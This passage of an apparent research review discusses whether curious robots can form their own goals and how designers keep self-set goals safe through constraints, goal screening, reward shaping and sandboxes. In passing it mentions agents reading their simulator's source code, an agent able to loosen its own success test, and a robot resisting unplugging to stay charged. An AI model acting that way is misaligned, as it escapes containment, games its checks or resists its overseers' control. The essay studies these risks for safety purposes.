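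This is a serious objection, but it is about how much searching the robot would have to do. If opening the coconut takes seven actions in the right order, out of 20 possible actions at each step, blind guessing needs about 1.3 billion attempts on average, or 40 years at one attempt per second. If the robot could recognise each correct step and keep it, it would need only about 140 attempts. The objection therefore depends on whether anything can mark a step as worth keeping before the robot knows what it leads to.

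Intrinsic rewards can sometimes lead an agent to find uses for objects that nobody told it about. Forestier and colleagues' humanoid robot practised whatever it was getting better at, and progressed from moving the joysticks to moving the ball, although nobody had told it that the joysticks would help. But its designers had told it which 15 objects to track, so it didn't have to discover that a joystick was worth noticing.

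### What a fixed set of actions rules out

A fixed set of actions and sensors does limit what an agent can discover, sometimes very tightly. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) describes a simulated agent that learned to use one tool to reach vertically and another to reach horizontally. When the reward moved to a place that required reaching in both directions, the agent made a combined tool. The tool was new to the agent, but the designers had described tools by two yes-or-no affordances, which have only four combinations. Roli and colleagues say algorithms can produce this kind of novelty.

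The limit is much looser for a robot in the physical world. Its commands specify how its joints move, and physics determines what happens to the things it touches. In the LEGO example, a robot arm could pick up the tape and the cutter with the same commands it uses for the bricks, and the designer who wrote those commands didn't decide what shapes it could cut. People also act through a fixed set of muscles, and they can still find new uses for objects, such as cracking a coconut on an engine block.

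Roli and colleagues accept that robots can learn from their surroundings, but argue that a robot still can't tell which patterns in its sensor data deserve a new concept, or which of them matter for its goals. AI researchers call these the symbol grounding problem and the frame problem.

The evidence partly goes against this argument. The wheeled robot built by Manoury and colleagues created and deleted its own affordances instead of working from a list. In *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, a vision-language model can add to another robot's list. A defender can answer that Manoury and colleagues chose what their robot measured, and that the vision-language model gets its suggestions from human language. Roli and colleagues similarly say that in deep learning, the choice of data and training method implicitly defines what the system can find.

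But "implicitly" must have a limit. If it covers everything a system could ever reach from its starting point, then no discovery counts as new, whoever makes it.

### The mid-jump throw

The island agents discovered the mid-jump throw, although Cloos and colleagues hadn't known that a block thrown in their simulator picks up the speed of a jump. If "predefined" means that the designers had listed a possibility or at least knew of it, this one discovery shows that an algorithm can go beyond what is predefined.

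A defender of the argument can point out that the agents had only six commands, that a mid-jump throw combines two of them, and that the rule about speed was already in the island's code. Roli and colleagues make the same point about Avida, a simulation in which small programs evolve. Some of these programs find new sources of food, but only because the designers had made those things edible. By the same reasoning, a chess program's surprising move isn't truly new, because it follows from the rules and the program.

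However, the rule about throwing was in the island's program, not in the agents'. The agents couldn't read the island's code and had to find the rule by experiment, as a physicist would. A person who played on the same island with the same six commands could also discover only what the code allows. If the person's discovery counts as new but an agent's doesn't, the reason can't be that someone predefined the possibilities.

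The better defence is that the language model behind the agents had learned a lot of physics from human writing. It applied an idea it already had to a new situation, so the throw is weak evidence that a machine can form a new concept.

Another episode comes closer to what Roli and colleagues call jury-rigging, which means solving a problem with whatever is at hand. An agent was trying to put the island's ring around its own body. None of its six commands is for wearing things, and the command for placing objects failed. Anything that walks off the edge of the island reappears at a fixed spot, so the agent laid the ring on that spot, walked off the edge, and reappeared inside the ring.

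### Jaeger's claim that goals need a self-made body

Roli and colleagues argue that all these limits exist because an algorithm can't want anything. They say that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its own internal organisation. This is hard to defend as a description of learning agents, because a trained network's weights are a record of its history, and so are the notes that the island agents kept.

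Jaeger (2023) makes a stronger argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, based on where goals come from. Jaeger argues that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, which nobody gave it. It has this goal because it constantly makes and repairs its own parts. A program's goals, in Jaeger's view, always come from the people who wrote or trained it, even if the task is as general as finding patterns in text.

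*The Cyborg Myth* illustrates this self-manufacture with a cell. Enzymes, which are folded proteins, help build new protein chains. These chains fold into working shapes only if the cell's acidity and chemical concentrations are right. Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain these conditions by controlling what goes in and out. Each process depends on the others, and the cell carries out all of them. Jaeger concludes that a cell keeps remaking its own rules, so nobody can define all its possible states in advance. In a computer, by contrast, hardware and software are separate, and a program can't rebuild the machine it runs on.

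Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) add in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that real motivation can arise only in something that is in danger of ceasing to exist. A living thing faces what they call a "large world", in which it must work out what matters before it has a well-defined problem to solve. An algorithm operates in a "small world", such as chess, in which every problem is already well defined.

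Jaeger restated the view in July 2026, in an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026). He said that a computer has only "pre-programmed values", and that nothing is good or bad for a thing that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. He also said that people will probably build sentient machines at some point, but that these would be living systems and no longer real machines. *The Cyborg Myth* allows for life based on a completely different chemistry, so he doesn't object to unfamiliar materials.

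This is a good account of how one goal, staying alive, could arise without a designer. It is less clear that every other goal depends on that one. People spend years on mountaineering or chess problems, which do little for their survival and sometimes threaten it. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice as helping relatives or other members of the species, but that doesn't explain mountaineering. If a person's goals can end up having so little to do with survival, a machine might have similar goals without starting from survival at all. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation, at least if the "self" is narrow.

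Jaeger's reply to one obvious objection also seems weak. The objection is that software could run a factory that builds all the hardware, including the factory's own machines. Jaeger answers that someone from outside would have had to make the first machines. But this problem concerns how the factory starts, and he acknowledges that life has a starting problem too, since all of a cell's processes need one another from the beginning.

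Other researchers distinguish organisms from machines differently, or reject a sharp distinction. The philosopher Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, agrees that today's AI agents act for purposes that others impose on them, while organisms have their own. But Shea doesn't think such purposes require biology, and sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop them. Hossaini, an engineering researcher at King's College London, thinks the kind of agency found in bacteria could emerge in digital systems, even without high intelligence. The biologist Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, rejects any sharp distinction between organisms and machines, although he also finds the usual computational view of the mind inadequate. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, rejects two concepts that Jaeger's account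 relies on.

### When someone else designed the reward

A separate objection would stand even if robots discovered new affordances every day. An agent that follows its curiosity is still following a formula that an engineer chose. Roli and colleagues say that even a reward not tied to any task is "an imposed external choice". This is true of the systems described so far, because someone decided that the agent should seek novelty or learning progress, or rely on a language model to judge what is interesting.

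But choosing the reward doesn't determine the goals. The same learning-progress formula could lead one robot arm to practise opening a drawer and another, in a different room, to practise turning a tap, even if the engineer didn't know that the rooms contained a drawer or a tap.

People didn't choose their basic drives either. Jaeger accepts this, saying in the Brain Inspired interview that evolution gives an organism "a set of parameters to begin with". If an outside origin were enough to make a goal someone else's, an animal looking for food wouldn't have a goal of its own. A goal can be one's own even if someone shaped the underlying drive on purpose, as an engineer does and evolution doesn't. Suppose parents could edit an embryo's genes to make their child more curious. If the child later became fascinated by beetles, that interest would still be the child's own.

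Jaeger's better answer is that evolution only adjusts a drive that already comes from the organism's need to maintain itself. A bacterium that prefers toxins to sugar dies, but a robot whose novelty reward makes it watch a rolling ball for a week is no worse off if someone keeps it powered. This difference between today's robots and living things is real, but it would shrink if a robot had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts.

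People can also sometimes change their standards. Someone can fast despite being hungry, or decide that an old ambition was silly, but RATs never changes the formula it uses to score tasks. An agent could learn to adjust the balance between several internal rewards, but it would still follow some fixed rule in doing so. Jaeger makes the same point about programs that rewrite their own rules. Nobody knows whether people also follow a fixed rule at some level.

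### Making the dispute more than verbal

Part of the disagreement is about words. If only living things can have goals by definition, no experiment could show that a robot has one. Jaeger denies that his argument is "just semantics". In the Brain Inspired interview, he says that concepts are tools, and that his concepts help researchers see differences with practical consequences. For example, companies that replace staff with AI will find that they can't hold an algorithm responsible for its decisions. He also says that his argument is logical rather than empirical, because the limits on machines follow from their design.

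Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that observing behaviour may not be enough to tell real agency from a good imitation. They reply that their account also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a reason to use the account in biology, but it doesn't help predict whether a robot will discover a use for the corner of an engine block.

Still, a counterexample could refute the claim that no algorithm can find new goals. Researchers could test the claim by putting a robot arm in a workshop full of unfamiliar objects, after its designers had listed every use they could think of. The arm would explore without a task, and judges would count the unlisted uses it could repeat on purpose. For comparison, people would control an identical arm through the same camera and commands, with the same number of attempts. If the people kept finding unlisted uses and the robot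 never did, that would support Roli and colleagues. If the robot found them too, defenders of the claim would have to give it up or say that the people's discoveries were also predefined.

Testing Jaeger's claim about self-manufacture requires a different experiment. Two robots could run the same learning program, one handling its own power and repairs and the other maintained by people. Supporters of the claim would first have to say how much self-maintenance is enough to matter, and what the self-maintaining robot should then do differently. Work on such a measure may be starting. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) describes a new project to make the idea of an autonomous agent "scientifically tractable". The project draws on the neurobiologist Francisco Varela's distinction between a logic of control, which studies a system from the outside through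 its parts and their interactions, and a logic of autonomy.

Supporters of Jaeger's view also expect a machine with its own goals to be hard to manage. Roli and colleagues warn that people might not be able to control it, and Jaeger compares it to a cat, which doesn't necessarily do what you want. A robot that picks its goals by learning progress could also be hard to control, whether or not those goals count as its own.

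## Keeping self-set goals within the designers' purposes

Suppose a home robot that is rewarded for learning progress discovers that pushing down a handle opens a door. Without anyone having programmed it to, it can now follow its owner into the kitchen, which is useful, but it can also open the front door in the middle of the night. Both abilities come from the same freedom to explore, and the reward is the same for both because the robot can learn as much by practising on one door as on the other.

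Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, call this the autonomy-alignment problem. People want a robot to do some things and avoid others, and they leave the rest up to the robot. They need to forbid enough to keep it from opening the front door, but not so much that it never learns to open the kitchen door. Baldassarre and colleagues compare this trade-off with the choice every reinforcement learning agent faces between using what it knows and exploring, except that the robot is choosing among objectives instead of actions.

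### Purposes, desires and goals

The framework separates people's purposes, such as "keep me company", from the robot's desires, which are its internal versions of those purposes. It separates both from the robot's goals, which are specific to a setting, such as being next to the armchair in this living room. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot acquires others, called missions, later, either from what people tell or show it or by creating them to serve desires it already has.

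Formally, the robot describes situations in some internal code e and gives each description a utility u(e). A purpose is the set of descriptions whose utility isn't zero:

P = { e : u(e) ≠ 0 }

Negative utilities mark outcomes to avoid. In a particular home, the purpose picks out the set of observations o that the robot's encoding function f maps into P:

G = { o : f(o) ∈ P }

The robot is aligned with a person if the same states of the world fulfil both their goals. The two can therefore represent "company" in completely different ways, as long as the same situations count as company for both.

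### One home, three problems

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary robot in a home with a person and a battery charger. The person wants company during the day, and the robot has a built-in need to recharge.

The alignment problem is to give the robot a desire that matches the person's purpose. The robot's mission is to be near a smiling person in the daytime. Because the mission doesn't cover nights, the robot passes close to the sleeping person on its way to the charger and disturbs them. The person then adds a negative utility for approaching people at night. A smile is also a doubtful test of whether company is welcome, because the robot might mistake a framed photograph for a smiling person. Designers could build the desire in from the start, but they might get it wrong for this household. The person could explain their purpose in words, which are ambiguous,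 or approve and reject examples, which takes time and may not cover new situations.

The grounding problem is to work out what the desire means in this home. If the person sits in an open living room, the robot only has to go there. If they spend the morning behind a closed kitchen door, it has to set itself the goal of opening the door. Baldassarre and colleagues give opening doors as an example of a useful intermediate skill. But the mission doesn't specify which doors the robot should leave alone. An open front door has a utility of zero for "company", so the robot has no reason to avoid opening it, and a built-in need to learn new skills would give it a reason to try.

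The arbitration problem is to choose between desires that conflict. One method gives each desire i a priority πᵢ and adds up the results:

total utility = Σ πᵢuᵢ

At first, company has a priority of 10 and charging a priority of 2, so the robot visits the person all day and risks running out of power. The person lowers the priority of company to 5, and the robot then recharges when it needs to. This works only if the utilities are on suitable scales. With priorities of 5 and 2, the robot chooses charging only when the utility of charging is more than 2.5 times that of a visit. If both utilities run from 0 to 1 and a visit always has a utility of 1, the robot will still never recharge during the day.

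The robot could also choose among desires at random, favouring those with higher scores:

probability of i = exp(βπᵢuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βπⱼuⱼ)

A larger β makes the robot choose the highest score more consistently. Suppose β is 1, letting the person sleep scores 6, and practising a new skill in the bedroom scores 1. The robot will practise in the bedroom about seven times in 1,000 choices. That might be acceptable if the practice only makes noise, but not if it could injure someone. For safety, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest a strict hierarchy, in which the robot satisfies the most important desire before it considers any other. But if that desire is to pose no risk, and every movement carries some risk, the robot will never move.

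For simplicity, the framework covers only end states. This is a serious limitation in a home, where many prohibitions apply to what a robot does on the way to its goal. A robot could knock over a lamp and still end up beside its owner as intended. Baldassarre and colleagues also leave a detailed treatment of ethics for later. Their scenario consists of eight imagined trials, so it illustrates the problems but provides no evidence that the solutions work.

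### Experiments with purposes

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* tested one part of the idea on a simulated arm with three cubes and two boxes. A user gave the arm a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model picked out the relevant objects. The arm then started near a relevant cube. Its reward had three equally weighted parts: disagreement among its world models, a bonus for having the gripper within 15 cm of the cube, and a bonus for lifting the cube at least 5 cm.

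With a purpose, the arm did much better on tasks with the relevant cube than two methods that explored without a purpose. It learned to put the cube in a box, which the other methods never began to learn. It did somewhat worse on unrelated tasks, and this drop directly measures how much discovery is lost by focusing, though only roughly, because there were only three training runs for each purpose. The bonus for lifting would also help with picking up any object, so relevance may explain only part of the gain. The REAL competitions barred rewards for approaching a particular object, but here the user, not the designer, decides which objects matter.

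In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) used three language models to turn a vague request into something a robot can pursue. The first asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has understood. The second breaks the request into weighted missions. The third writes a formula for each mission, called a "drive", which is zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and larger the further it is from doing so. For example, if x is the red apple's position across the table, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, the drive for having the apple on the right is max(0, 0.5 − x). With the apple at 0.2, the drive is 0.3.

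Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tried 15 vague requests for each of three tasks, such as "Place the apples where they belong". Asking the user questions brought the model's description of the task much closer to a detailed one written by hand. It took 4.5 rounds of questions on average, or 3 if the user also supplied a picture of the intended result. Even so, the drives for stacking cylinders by size were invalid in 6 of 15 cases. When a request was still ambiguous, repeated runs often produced different drives. The researchers suggest asking the user more questions when the drives differ, which seems a sensible check that takes little extra work.

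They also tested the whole system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, the robot usually needed three or four steps, close to the minimum.

Both experiments belong to a European project described on ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* page. The project was due to end in September 2026 and planned demonstrations in farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. The experiments are reasonable evidence that people can direct a curious robot towards what they want. Neither tested whether a robot would leave something alone if it found it interesting but wasn't supposed to touch it.

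### Four safeguards and what they cost

To prevent unwanted goals, a builder can restrict the goal space, screen each proposed goal, reduce the reward for irrelevant goals, or confine exploration to a sandbox and review the results. The table shows how each safeguard would apply to the home robot's two doors.

| Safeguard | Kitchen door (useful, but not on any list) | Front door (unwanted) |
|---|---|---|
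| Allow only goals about people and the charger | The robot never practises opening it | The robot never practises opening it |
| Screen each proposed goal | The robot learns to open it if the screen accepts the goal | The robot learns to open it if the screen misses the danger |
| Reduce the reward for irrelevant goals | The robot learns to open it if the formula recognises its relevance | The robot may turn to it after mastering more relevant goals |
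| Explore in a simulated home, then review | The robot learns to open it if the simulated door is realistic | The robot learns to open it, and a reviewer may remove the skill |

Restricting the goal space gives the builder the most control over what the robot aims for, but it also limits discovery the most. It doesn't prevent side effects, because a robot can still break things while pursuing a permitted goal. To prevent those, the builder needs a separate limit on where the robot may go or what it may touch. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) tested such limits on simulated agents that had to reach a destination, in some tasks while avoiding a forbidden region. An explicit constraint reliably kept agents out, while adjusting the reward or ending an attempt when the agent broke the rule did not. People had set the destinations, but the same kind of constraint could apply to an agent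 that chooses its own.

Screening keeps the goal space open, but its drawbacks depend on how often the screen makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 goals a robot proposes are harmful, and the screen catches nine of them but also rejects a tenth of the harmless ones. The robot then loses 99 harmless goals and can still pursue one harmful goal. If the screen is most likely to reject unfamiliar goals, the 99 will include many of the most original ones.

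*Synergetic Autonomous Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical proposal, attaches a success test, a budget, an expiry date and a way to undo the result to every goal. A new subgoal inherits the duties of the goal it serves, and the agent can't complete it by weakening a safety rule. According to the proposal, an agent that can rewrite its own success test could declare any goal achieved. When one of Eko's copies on the island corrected its juggling test, it made the rules stricter, but it could just as easily have loosened them.

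Reducing the reward for irrelevant goals preserves more freedom, but it can stop working as the robot masters the relevant ones. Suppose the robot scores each goal by multiplying its learning progress by the goal's relevance, which is 1 for opening the kitchen door and 0.1 for opening the front door. Once the robot has nearly mastered the kitchen door, its learning progress there might be 0.01, which gives a score of 0.01. If its learning progress on the front door would be 0.20, that door scores 0.02, so the robot practises on it. A relevance of zero would prevent this, but someone would have to identify the unwanted goal beforehand.

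Agents can explore most freely in a sandbox. *Habitats* (2026), a system that automatically writes new objectives for agents as executable code, runs only in sandboxed simulations that save the code and a record of what happened. According to its responsible-use statement, real-world use would also require restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and reverse its changes.

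An agent in a sandbox can discover only what the simulation contains, and some of its discoveries won't work elsewhere. The island agents' mid-jump throw, for example, depended on their simulator's rule about speed. The sandbox must also contain the agent securely, since some of those agents managed to read the simulator's source code. Reviewers also have to recognise dangerous skills, and a skill listed as "opens doors" might look harmless.

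Builders can combine these methods. The home robot could explore freely in simulation and have a hard constraint on the real front door. This would keep most of the discoveries, including the kitchen door, but it would protect only against dangers that someone had thought of.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that this conflict affects any process that keeps producing new things. They imagine two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including how to make better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and whom they may tell, which is safer but probably slows progress a great deal. Nobody knows exactly where to aim between these extremes.

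They explain why control is difficult by separating what designers hope for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agent comes to want. As an example, they imagine that evolution aimed to create beneficial intelligence. It rewarded survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with that aim. The people it produced want food and sex but use birth control, so their wants also differ from what was rewarded. A robot that sets its own goals can depart from what people hope for in the same two ways. For example, its owner may want company while its designers reward learning progress, and the robot may develop a habit of opening doors.

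AI safety researchers usually try to close such gaps. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans stopped simply maximising their offspring. They suggest that designers of open-ended systems might sometimes want agents to move beyond their original reward too. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from the reward as a failure. But people judge their own departure from evolution's objective by human standards. When a robot departs from its reward, the objective it abandons is its designers', and they may not like the result.

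Their evidence from animals is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. The successes came from breeders who chose among animals in their care, while the failures involved animals loose in the wild. If the comparison holds for AI at all, it favours reviewing what an agent has learned before releasing it.

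Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations because little evidence existed. They propose a test in which an agent must find as many new behaviours as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall. They also ask what it would take to be confident of such safety. To be 95% confident that a robot breaks a rule in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a violation. At one attempt a minute, that takes 50 hours, and the testers may have to start again whenever the robot learns something new. Supervising every attempt would also take people a lot of time, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do some of the supervision.

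Later papers disagree about how far existing methods will help. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats open-ended search as an extreme form of exploration, and suggests adapting methods such as penalising an agent for changing its surroundings too much. Such a penalty could hinder a robot like H-GRAIL, which finds its goals by noticing changes. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that alignment is a different problem when an agent's objectives keep evolving, because guidance that worked early on may stop working.

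Some evidence now supports that concern. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined in agents that modified their own models, memories, tools or workflows. The "unsafe completion rate" of one agent, SEAgent, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In other experiments, agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on risky ones. One safety review before deployment therefore isn't enough for an agent that keeps learning, although this decline in safety isn't the same as choosing harmful goals.

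### Whether bounded play is safe

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish synthetic from authentic intrinsic motivation. They consider the formulas used in reinforcement learning a synthetic approximation that is useful because it can help agents find several solutions to a problem. An agent with authentic intrinsic motivation would take an interest in a task for its own sake, or change the task to make it more enjoyable. They warn that such an agent might choose tasks that are useless or too far from what people asked for, and could escape human control. They add that an agent able to set its own goals and write its own reward functions might stop being a useful creative tool.

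This is a conceptual warning about something they think today's language-model agents lack. The distinction also matters less for safety than it seems, because a synthetic reward for learning progress is enough to lead the home robot to open the front door.

The argument for bounded play is that curiosity can be useful if the agent has nothing valuable or dangerous within reach. PlayWorld's arm and the island agents both benefited from playing this way, and Cloos and colleagues argue for giving agents safe playgrounds. These examples are good evidence that confined play can be worthwhile, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do with the same skills in someone's home.

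Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that fear of rogue AI is misplaced, at least for language models. Like Jaeger, Heylighen traces values to living things' need to maintain themselves. Language models lack this need, so they have no drive to survive or dominate, and their goals come from users' prompts. Heylighen sees the real challenge as making sure they apply the ethical values they have absorbed from human writing.

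But designers can add drives that a language model lacks. The needs in Baldassarre and colleagues' framework include keeping the battery charged and protecting the robot's own parts. A robot with a strong need to stay charged might resist when its owner tries to unplug the charger. Its designers would have to rank the owner's decision above that need and test whether the ranking still holds after the robot has learned new skills.
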